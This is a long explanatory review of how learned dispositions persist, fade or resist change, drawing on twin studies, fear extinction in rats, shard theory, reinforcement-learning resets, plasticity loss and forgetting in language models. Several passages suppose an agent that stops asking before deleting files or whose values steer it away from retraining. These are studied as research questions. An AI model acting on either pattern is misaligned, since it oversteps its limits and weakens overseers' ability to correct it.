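Childhood can also introduce people to possibilities they would never otherwise have considered. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. The average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living there as an adult, but the chance is much higher for someone who grew up there. Few people ever try living in Churubusco, whereas nearly everyone has tried being dishonest or vain by adulthood and found out whether it suits them. Continuous learning can replace a childhood pattern only with something the person has tried.

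### Sotala's objections

Kaj Sotala, who writes about emotional learning and coaches people in techniques from therapy, found the near-zero results hard to reconcile with that experience. When Sotala asks people about a problem, they often bring up their childhood, even if none of the questions mention it.

One of Sotala's objections is that parents may affect each child differently. A mother who pushes her children to socialise might help an outgoing child and overwhelm a shy one. Suppose the benefit and the harm are equally large. If the siblings' temperaments are unrelated, her parenting changes both children without making them more alike, so its effect counts towards E. If temperament is inherited, much of the effect counts towards A. The effect doesn't appear in C in either case, although it may last for life.

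Sotala also cited research on how similarly parents treat siblings. The correlation was about 0.70 according to parents, but only about 0.25 according to children and 0.20 according to observers. Byrnes replied that parents may apply the same rules to everyone and still punish a defiant child far more than an obedient one. The child's personality would then explain the treatment rather than result from it. Byrnes added that a parent who is good at raising one child should do better than chance with the others. Adoptive homes range from devoted to neglectful. If parenting had large effects on clearly good or bad outcomes, such as addiction or depression, adoptive siblings should resemble each other in these as adults, and they mostly don't.

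Sotala then pointed to a Swedish study that attributed 26% of the variation in criminal behaviour up to early adulthood to the shared environment, and asked how such behaviour could have no later effects. Byrnes agreed that the family matters a great deal while children live at home. Some apparently adult measures, such as whether someone has ever been arrested, also partly reflect those years. Byrnes thought severe abuse probably does have lasting effects but is too rare for most studies to detect them.

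Sotala's revised position was that parents have few *predictable* effects on what their children become. When Byrnes asked whether this made any practical difference, Sotala could think of none for parents, but it does matter to whether dispositions persist. Byrnes's argument seems strong against the idea that good parenting generally produces better-adjusted adults, but it doesn't apply to a fear that one child acquired from one dog. Such a fear would be part of the nonshared environment (E), which is large. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* quotes an early twin study in which the environment accounted for at least half of the variance in personality, almost none of it shared by twins. But E also includes chance and measurement error, so its size doesn't show how much of it is lasting experience.

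In a discussion with Sotala about adults with childhood phobias, Byrnes suggested that a frightening encounter might have strengthened a connection in the brain between spiders and fear. The adult's fear would then depend on that connection, not on the memory of the encounter. Sotala thought this was true of some cases but not others. In a traumatic flashback, the memory itself seems to cause the distress. In other cases, people have a general expectation, perhaps built from many experiences, but can recall none of them.

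### Fear that fades and comes back

Experiments on fear show more directly what remains after a disposition has faded. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which described how mice learned from the absence of familiar objects, treats extinction as unlearning. With a learning rate of 0.3, each tone without a shock removes 30% of the remaining fear, and after ten such tones less than 3% is left. A rat in this state should be almost indistinguishable from one that never learned the fear. But extinguished fear can return in several ways:

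- **With time.** In 2002 Gregory Quirk extinguished rats' fear of a tone and tested them after delays of up to two weeks. The longer the delay, the more they froze, and by the tenth day the fear had fully returned. It then faded faster than it had the first time, so the rats had kept something from the earlier extinction too.
- **In another place.** In 1983 Mark Bouton and David King taught rats to fear a tone in one chamber and extinguished the fear in a different one. When the rats heard the tone in the original chamber again, the fear returned.
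- **After a reminder.** In 1975 Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth extinguished rats' fear of a tone and then gave them shocks without it. The next time the rats heard the tone, they were afraid of it again.

The usual explanation, which Bouton did much to develop, is that extinction teaches the animal something new. The rat learns that the tone can also be safe, but this lesson depends more on the time and place of learning than the original fear did. Something similar seems to happen in people. In 2002 Jayson Mystkowski and colleagues treated people who were afraid of spiders, and more fear returned among those who later met a spider in an unfamiliar setting.

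Like the mice that recovered a forgotten object memory after a reminder, these rats had kept a trace that no longer affected their behaviour. But they had learned that the tone no longer predicted a shock, rather than simply losing access to the trace. Their loss of fear was therefore a revision, justified as long as the tone still predicted no shock, even though the old disposition remained.

This matters for testing agents, because an agent that has stopped asking before it deletes files might ask again if a task resembles those from its early training, or after a single reward for asking. Some language models revert towards earlier behaviour after further fine-tuning. Recovery with time has no direct counterpart in agents, because their weights don't change between training runs.

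### Changing the old memory itself

Extinction leaves much of the original fear intact, so researchers have looked for ways to alter the fear memory itself. Their main hope has been reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so that the brain has to store it again. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported evidence of this in rats. They played a tone the rats had learned to fear, then injected the amygdala, a region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats later froze much less at the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not just heard the tone.

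In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a drug-free version for people. Participants learned to expect a shock when they saw a coloured square, and the researchers measured their fear by how much they sweated. A day later, some saw the square once as a reminder, waited ten minutes and then went through extinction, in which the square appeared repeatedly without a shock. Their fear didn't return the following day, but it did in people who had waited six hours after the reminder or had received none. If reminders briefly make a memory changeable, therapists could use them to treat phobias permanently.

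The replication record is poor, however. In a preregistered 2017 study, Laura Luyten and Tom Beckers failed to reproduce a similar effect in rats. In 2020 Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues re-examined the data from Schiller's experiment and found that the result depended on which participants the researchers had excluded. Their own registered replication found no lasting reduction in fear. Luyten, Beckers and colleagues also gave rats several drugs after a reminder of a feared sound, and reported in 2021 that none produced the expected amnesia. By contrast, a 2016 meta-analysis by Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues found a modest average benefit of extinction after a reminder in people, though results varied between studies.

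Recalled memories may well be open to change under some conditions, but nobody can yet produce the effect reliably. Even when a fear does not return in an experiment, the memory may still exist, because a different reminder or a longer wait might have revived it. We therefore think extinction is the better model for how learned fears usually fade.

### Values that steer away from change

In Byrnes's two stories, experience either reshapes old dispositions or leaves them unchanged. But people also choose many of their experiences, and their dispositions can influence those choices. This idea is central to shard theory, a research programme on how reward shapes the values of people and artificial agents.

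A "shard" is a learned influence on behaviour that becomes active in certain situations, such as a toddler's tendency to reach for a lollipop. According to the overview *Shard Theory*, reward strengthens whatever influences were active shortly before it. As the learner comes to understand the world better, its values can begin to affect which rewards it will receive:

1. The learner predicts that some experience would be rewarding.
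2. It also predicts that the reward would strengthen a tendency that conflicts with its current values.
3. Those values still control its behaviour, so it avoids the experience.

The overview gives the example of a student who dislikes her selfish streak and turns down a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more selfish. Many people likewise avoid heroin because they know how rewarding it would be and foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

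This protection doesn't extend to everything people have learned. On the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope, one of the theory's main researchers, observed that a programmer who wants to remain a good person might happily take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, reversing her current strengths. She would consider it a loss to stop being a good person, but not to have her programming strengths reversed.

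It is much less clear how often people protect their values like this. Byrnes doubts that most adults even try to stop their values from drifting, or would know how. The twin studies also give little evidence that the values parents teach are well protected, though some children may only have complied with their parents without ever holding those values. Even the overview says the theory can't explain how people get better at learning from old mistakes, and it rates the theory's chances of success as low.

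A disposition can also resist retraining without any foresight by the agent, because reinforcement learning only rewards actions that the agent tries. Take the toy agent with two weights and a learning rate of 1, and suppose early training has left it asking before it deletes files 99% of the time. If deleting without asking now earns a reward of 1 and asking earns nothing, the habit of asking changes slowly at first and then quickly. On average, the agent faces 100 decisions about deleting files before it first deletes without asking. That reward raises the probability of deleting without asking from 1% to about 7%. The next unasked deletion takes about 15 more decisions and raises the probability to 32%, and the third takes about 3 more and raises it to 65%.

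This agent merely had little experience of the alternative; it wasn't protecting anything. An experiment would have to rule out this explanation to show that values preserve themselves.

### The jumping game

Peli Grietzer describes a case in which an agent does try the rewarded action. A man who cares about mathematics and studies it every evening takes ketamine before a session without knowing what it does. He enjoys himself but studies terribly. The pleasure strengthens his tendency to take ketamine before studying. But he has also learned that the drug ruins his studying, and if he cares enough about mathematics, that knowledge will stop him from doing it again.

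In this example, the man can learn faster than his habits change. One reward strengthens a habit only slightly, but one experience can teach him what ketamine does to his work. He can then act on that knowledge, guided by his existing values, before the new habit grows strong. If the same is true of an agent, it could explore fairly freely without losing its values or needing to reflect on them.

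Grietzer proposed a test in a simple game:

1. Train an agent that earns rewards by jumping high.
2. Add items that raise or lower how high it can jump, and continue training.
3. Introduce green potions that lower its jumps but multiply its reward by enough to leave it better off.

For example, a green potion might cut the agent's jumps from 10 units to 8 but double the reward for each unit, so that a jump earns 16 instead of 10. An agent that simply learns from reward should come to drink green potions. Grietzer tentatively predicted that the agent would try them and then avoid them, because it had already learned to avoid things that lower its jumps. Grietzer also suggested red potions, which raise the agent's jumps but reduce its total reward. Repeated experience with these might teach the agent to represent reward separately from jumping, and so change how it responds to green potions.

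When someone later asked, Grietzer had not run the experiment but hoped to try something like it. As far as we know, nobody has run it since. The closest work we know of is *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), which looked inside a small agent for a general ability to reason towards goals. It found only reflexes tied to particular goals, which the researcher could partly redirect. If small agents mostly work like this, the agent in the jumping game might not use its knowledge of potions the way the man uses his knowledge of ketamine, and we could infer little about more capable agents from a failure there.

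Avoiding the potions would also be ambiguous, since an agent that rarely drinks them receives few of the extra rewards. A better experiment would make a second group of agents drink green potions regularly for a while and then let them choose. If these agents also went back to avoiding the potions, the effect of their early training would have persisted despite a reward they had received many times. If they kept drinking, the first group probably hadn't tried the potions enough.

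### Parents, genes and developers

Memories of events can be checked against an original, as when Bartlett compared each retelling of "The War of the Ghosts" with the text. A habit of saying grace has no such original, so an adult who drops it hasn't made an error, though the change may suit her and disappoint her parents.

The person in Byrnes's continuous learning story has an advantage over a trained agent because nobody replaces her innate reward function, though it changes somewhat as she grows up, for instance at puberty. As she tries new ways of living, she tends to settle on ones that suit her better, so she often has reason to welcome the loss of a childhood habit. Developers usually give an agent a new reward in a new stage of training. As its old dispositions fade, the agent moves towards whatever that reward favours, and it has no innate preferences like hers to guide it.

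Parents' limited influence on their children is also weak evidence about how much developers can influence an agent. Parents can't see their children's thoughts, and Byrnes points out that they may offer praise a few times a day while a child finds her own defiant thoughts rewarding thousands of times. Developers usually control the reward for everything the agent does in training. They have hopes for the learner, as parents do, but they also determine what it finds rewarding, as genes do. The agent can still lose a habit they wanted it to keep if the reward they set doesn't match their hopes.

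## Agents held back by their early training

An agent can also have the opposite problem, where its early training lasts too well and keeps it from learning anything better. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) compare an agent with this primacy bias to a guitarist who spends long nights practising a hard passage with strained fingering. A friend shows him an easier way, which he understands and can play, but in rehearsal he keeps going back to the old one. The researchers suggest that he would do better to forget the old fingering, and that some agents would also benefit from forgetting.

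### Resetting the network and keeping the experience

The agents learned from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic, a common algorithm. They let it collect 100 steps of experience, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the robot had still not recovered.

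The agent's later experience was probably good enough to learn from. In a second experiment, a robot that updated its network nine times per step learned badly. But when the researchers gave its buffer of stored experience to a new, untrained agent, that agent soon ran well.

They therefore tried a simple remedy:

1. Train the agent as usual and keep its past steps in the buffer.
2. At fixed intervals, replace the weights in the last layers of its network with new random ones.
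3. Keep the buffer and carry on training.

For Atari games, the researchers replaced the last of the agent's five layers every 20,000 steps. Across 26 games, this raised the typical score from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Scores rose in 18 games and fell in eight, including Pong, where the average in-game score dropped from 2.1 to −9.0.

The simulated robots had smaller networks, so the researchers replaced all the weights every 200,000 steps. The table gives typical scores over ten tasks, out of a possible 1,000.

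| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets seemed to make the agent perform worse, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Resets helped when the agent trained heavily on each step of experience, and this heavy training also caused most of the trouble. The fairest comparison is between the best scores, which were 500 without resets and 651 with them.

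Resets worked only because the agents kept their experience in the buffer. An agent often regained its earlier score within a few thousand steps of a reset. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

The buffer also lets the new weights learn from old experience more evenly. Suppose an agent trains once per step on one past step, which it picks at random from everything so far. At time t, each stored step has a 1 in t chance of selection. By time T, the agent has therefore used a step from time s about

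1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/T ≈ ln(T / s)

times. After a million steps, it has used step 1,000 about 6.9 times and step 500,000 only about 0.7 times. If a reset takes place at step 500,000, the new weights will have trained on each of those two steps about 0.7 times by the end. The reset discards the uneven training but keeps the experience.

### Overfitting or runaway estimates

Agents of this kind contain a network that estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward, with each step of delay reducing a reward by 1%. The network learns partly from its own estimates:

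value of an action = reward + 0.99 × estimated value of the next action

Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so no true value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. But an estimate that is too high raises the other estimates that depend on it, and they can keep growing.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) used a different task to repeat the experiment with excessive early training. The agents' value estimates became extremely large, even for the steps they had trained on. A network that had merely memorised its early experience would have estimated the values of those steps correctly. The agents could still learn afterwards, but they took longer to start learning when the early training had lasted longer.

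The trouble seems to begin when the agent estimates the value of actions it has never tried. Hussing and colleagues rescaled the features the network uses to calculate values, so that the feature vector always had a length of 1. After the same early training, agents with this change began learning immediately. On a set of standard control tasks, they did about as well with 8 updates per step as agents that used resets did with 32.

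This weakens the case for forgetting. If a reset helps mainly by clearing runaway estimates, an agent that never develops them doesn't need to forget what it learned early on. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this. Its agent kept improving without resets as the number of updates per step rose, while a version without the normalisation stopped improving above two updates per step.

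Resets still have some advantages. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated robots with noisy sensors on three tasks. Resets improved performance on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise. Resets alone beat resets combined with layer normalisation, a related technique, at every level of sensor noise, but the combination did better when the noise affected the robots' actions instead. In the worst case, value estimates again grew out of control, and Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing this matters more than preventing overfitting to early steps.

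### Networks that become harder to train

Networks that estimate no values can also become worse at learning, so runaway estimates can't be the whole explanation. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because a network can still perform its old tasks as well as before and be unable to learn a new one.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks can lose their ability to learn over a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 600 pictures of each. It was then tested on new pictures before training moved on to another pair. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling scores would mean that the network was losing this ability. On early tasks, networks reached up to 88% correct.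 By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept training it on all the earlier kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. Its previous training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a new network that had learned all 100 kinds from scratch.

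A reinforcement learning agent trained to make a simulated ant walk forwards efficiently did much worse. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the agent adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside such networks. First, many units became inactive. A typical unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, so if training leaves a unit calculating x − 5, where x is always between 0 and 1, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the network's error, so further training doesn't change them. Second, the remaining weights grew, which may slow learning because an update of 0.01 changes a weight of 10 proportionally far less than a weight of 0.1.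 Third, units became more alike, and a hundred units that respond identically carry no more information than one.

It is still unclear which of these changes, if any, causes the problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) found that in the network that lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units did not grow for most of its training. Another network's weights shrank while its learning got worse. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) also found that the usual warning signs conflict. In one of its tests, weight size depended more on the network's design than on the training method.

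Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces units one at a time:

1. Score each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
2. Occasionally pick the unit with the lowest score and give it new random incoming weights.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that at first it has no effect on the rest of the network.
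4. Protect it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, this method replaced about one unit per layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, the method also kept the ant improving throughout training.

### More capacity without less memory

A reset removes what the old weights had learned and supplies new weights that can learn easily. Continual backpropagation suggests that supplying new weights may be enough, since it removes only units that contribute very little.

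Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, separated the two more cleanly. They froze the last layers of an agent's network and added two identical copies of those layers with new random weights. The agent's prediction then became

old layers + first copy − second copy

and only the first copy continued to learn. If the old layers predict 3 and each copy predicts 0.7, the result is 3 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 3, so the agent initially behaves exactly as before. If training later moves the first copy's prediction to −0.3, the result is 2. The old layers still contribute their 3, but the new ones correct it. This is a little like extinction in rats, where new learning suppresses a fear without removing it. (The network's earlier layers keep training, however, so the old predictions can still drift.)

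The results depended on why an agent had stopped improving. In the Atari game Phoenix, where the agent's score had stalled, the method doubled the final score. In Assault, it made no difference, apparently because the agent needed to start using an action it had neglected. Across 57 games, the method scored 20% higher overall than other ways of addressing plasticity loss during training.

The Phoenix result shows that an agent can escape a plateau without first losing what it knows. But the method doesn't always work. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried it at three points in training and saw little effect in a set of simulated rooms. The method was also ineffective on a set of robot control tasks.

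Other researchers think the removal itself is useful. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, propose a general method called forget-and-relearn. The forgetting step removes undesirable information, and relearning strengthens features that are useful under varied conditions. They use this to explain why several methods work for training image classifiers and for getting networks to develop a language. On this view, a network benefits because it relearns good features more readily than bad ones.

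In the mice that grew extra neurons, the evidence suggested that losing the old memory was what helped. For agents, the evidence for added capacity seems stronger. New units improve later learning in both brains and networks, but possibly for different reasons.

Ordinary further training can remove old learning without restoring an agent's ability to learn. An agent that stops asking permission before it deletes files has not necessarily become better at learning other things, and may have become worse if its training has been long enough.

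### Language models

Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Earlier training helped most of the models at first, but eventually all of them became slower to learn. The larger the model, the later this began:

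number of language blocks before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

A model twice the size can therefore train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before it declines. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but the largest model they tested had only 314 million parameters. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed throughout training, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

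*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a reset on models that, unlike those, were trained with reinforcement learning. Developers often train a language model to imitate good answers before they start reinforcement learning. The researchers overdid this stage with a 4-billion-parameter model, making 32 passes through a set of mathematics answers instead of two. The model then gave its most likely words such high probability that it rarely tried alternatives.

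To undo some of this, they averaged the model's weights with those it had before the imitation stage. For example, a weight that had risen from 0.2 to 1.0 fell to 0.6. They then restored the original weights of the units most responsible for the overconfidence. The table shows average scores on eight sets of test questions.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
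| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model lost nearly half of its score and then ended up ahead, which is the clearest case of useful forgetting in a language model that goes on to reinforcement learning. But stopping after two passes worked almost as well. When the researchers partly undid the two-pass model's training, its final score rose only from 17.0 to 17.6. It did better on unfamiliar kinds of question and worse on mathematics, the subject it had trained on. In customer service tests with a larger model, partly undoing the training also recovered most of the performance lost to overtraining, but the result was hardly better than with moderate training.

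*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of primacy bias to pretraining. In a small experiment, networks first learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much more common than others. The more uneven the mix of digits, the longer reinforcement learning took to teach the rare ones. A language model likewise improved mostly on mathematics problems it could already often solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which practice favours the problems a model solves at the start and reduces the number it can solve overall.

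Nguyen and colleagues partly overcame this by training only on hard problems. After long training, their model solved more of the problems that the original model could not, but it began to fail at easier ones. Staying close to its early training had slowed the model's progress on hard problems while preserving its ability on easier ones.

### Old learning in people

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people called proactive interference, in which something learned earlier makes it harder to remember something learned later. A person who learns to pair "table" with "river" and then "table" with "apple" may answer "river" when asked for the newer word. *The focus of attention is similar to other memory systems* describes how Benton Underwood re-examined earlier experiments and found that the more lists people had already learned, the worse they recalled a new one.

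But people have usually also learned the new word. According to *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, the old and new answers compete during the test. The interference can shrink or even reverse if people notice while learning that a pair has changed, and later remember the change. It also shrinks when the type of material changes, for instance from letters to words. *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?* explains that people then use the type of material as a cue to exclude earlier items, so they get past the old learning without erasing it.

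Proactive interference often arises at recall. The guitarist has this kind of problem, because he can play the new fingering but keeps choosing the old one. The four-legged robot, however, had not learned a better way to run, because its early training interfered with learning.

The remedy differs even more. Researchers decide when to reset an agent and which layers to replace, and a bad choice can hurt performance, as resetting the whole network noticeably did in the Atari experiments. Within the chosen layers, a reset removes good and bad lessons alike, and the agent sorts them out by training again on an exact record of its past. A guitarist can't erase a month of practice and relearn from an exact record of it.

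The exact record also limits what an agent can relearn after a reset. Suppose developers reset part of an agent that has learned to ask before deleting files. It will probably learn to ask again if its buffer contains examples of asking being rewarded. It may not if it learned the habit in an earlier stage of training and the developers kept no data from that stage. Its score could still rise even if it lost the habit, because these experiments measured improvement only by reward or accuracy.

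## What language models forget when reinforcement learning teaches them a new task

Developers who train a language model on a new task usually want it to keep its other abilities. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in small neural networks. Language models rarely forget so drastically, but later training often weakens some of their abilities.

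How much a language model forgets when it learns a new task seems to depend on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program scores them. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from what it currently produces. Two studies in 2025 found that on-policy training causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

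### The same task taught in two ways

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulation. Both training methods used the same prompts, and reinforcement learning rewarded only success. To measure forgetting, the researchers gave the language models six unrelated tests of abilities such as common sense and programming, and had the robot open and close drawers.

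The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well, because a method can seem to cause little forgetting just because it teaches very little. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on the old tests barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

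In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow precise instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. For supervised fine-tuning, the training answers came from a larger Llama model.

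The table shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement. GRPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model and method | Instructions | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
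| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways besides using the model's own answers. It usually discourages wrong answers, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. GRPO also adjusts each answer's reward by comparing it with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

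Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry task to test whether learning from wrong answers affects forgetting. They compared GRPO with a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, and they compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a method that also discouraged wrong answers from another model. The model forgot little under the first two methods, which used its own current answers, and more under the other two, so learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting.

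Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, which they ran without GRPO's comparison between answers, forgot about as little as models trained with GRPO. But they sometimes learned much less, so their low forgetting on Countdown is weak evidence. The general knowledge results for Llama are a fairer comparison because the gains from REINFORCE and supervised fine-tuning were fairly close, at 8.6 and 11.1 points. The losses were −0.1 points (a slight improvement) with REINFORCE and 38.5 points with supervised fine-tuning.

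The answers also had to be recent. In one test, a model answered each training question five times before training began, then trained on the correct answers in two passes and forgot a great deal. When it instead answered the questions again before each pass, it forgot little or nothing. This takes less computing than generating new answers at every training step.

### How far the model moves

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. If it is trained only on its own correct answers, B and C stay in a ratio of three to one, so it answers B 75% of the time and C 25%. If it is trained on labels that always say C, it always answers C. Both trained models are always correct, but the one trained on labels has changed more from the original.

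KL divergence measures the size of the change:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum over answers of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

For the model that kept its own correct answers, this is

0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.1) = 0.92

For the model that always says C, it is ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30. The minimum for a model that is always right is ln(1 / 0.4) = 0.92, where 0.4 is the old model's chance of being right. The labels add the other 1.39 by training the model to say C even though the old model gave B a higher probability, which the task didn't require.

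Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at whichever always-correct policy is closest to the starting one. They call this preference for small changes RL's Razor.

In their experiments, though, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), which swaps the two models in the formula. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes the same gap between theory and measurement. In the example, KL(old ‖ new) is infinite because answer A's probability has fallen to zero. A real model would still give A some probability. If the first model gave A 1%, and the second gave A and B 1% each, the divergences would be 2.09 and 3.25, so the order would be the same.

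### When a small move protects other abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the size of the move itself matters, using a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits and measured what it forgot about the clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the task had many solutions.

KL(old ‖ new), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning has no special protection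 against forgetting and helps mainly because it changes the model's outputs less.

This might work partly because many abilities share the same weights, so a small change in a model's answers is less likely than a large one to disturb other tasks. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, and weight changes predict forgetting poorly, which suggests that keeping the weights close to their original values isn't the whole explanation.

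The inference from a small move to preserved abilities can also fail. A model might change little on the new task and a lot elsewhere. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee, but only if developers measure the divergence on the *earlier* task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

loss of average reward ≤ √(H × d / 2)

where H is the number of tokens in an answer and d is the average KL divergence per token. For answers of 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Developers can't measure this for every earlier ability of a language model, since there are too many.

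An average can also hide a rare but important change. Suppose one in every 100 training tasks gives an agent a reason to ask before deleting a file. If the agent's chance of asking falls from 99% to 50%, the divergence on that decision is 0.64, but the average over all 100 tasks is only 0.0064.

Sometimes a model can't learn a new task through a small change in behaviour. If the original model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, an always-correct model must diverge from it by at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, training that resembled reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the new behaviour got further from the old.

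The measurements are mixed too. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across the two smaller models that Chen and colleagues examined. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results for each combination of model and task. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), scores for safety and helpfulness fell as divergence grew, but they fell less in larger models.

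The models trained on their own old answers seem to contradict the worked example, where keeping a model's own correct answers should change it the least. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 39.3 with this method and 4.1 with GRPO, and it lost 34.6 and 0.3 points on other tasks, respectively. The model probably learned the few saved answers too closely. In the example, if the only correct answer it had saved was C, repeated training on that answer would push it towards always answering C.

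### A theory of two kinds of forgetting

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour, where β is the share of old behaviour. The model can forget because β shrinks to zero or because the old behaviour drifts while keeping its share.

They represent supervised fine-tuning as training only on examples of the new behaviour. If old and new behaviour never overlap, and the model already has the new behaviour right, its error is

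ln(1 / (1 − β))

When the training data contains only the new task, the loss is 0.69 if half of the model's behaviour is old, 0.11 if a tenth is, and zero if none is. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model contains a perfect copy of it. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this. If they make up 10% of the data, the loss is lowest when 10% of the model's behaviour is old.

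The theory treats reinforcement learning as movement towards a target that already includes the old behaviour, and the model ends up keeping the right share of that behaviour. The old behaviour may still drift, but the limit on how strongly training pulls on it includes the factor e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between old and new behaviour relative to their spread. This factor is 0.61 when δ is 2 and 0.0003 when δ is 8.

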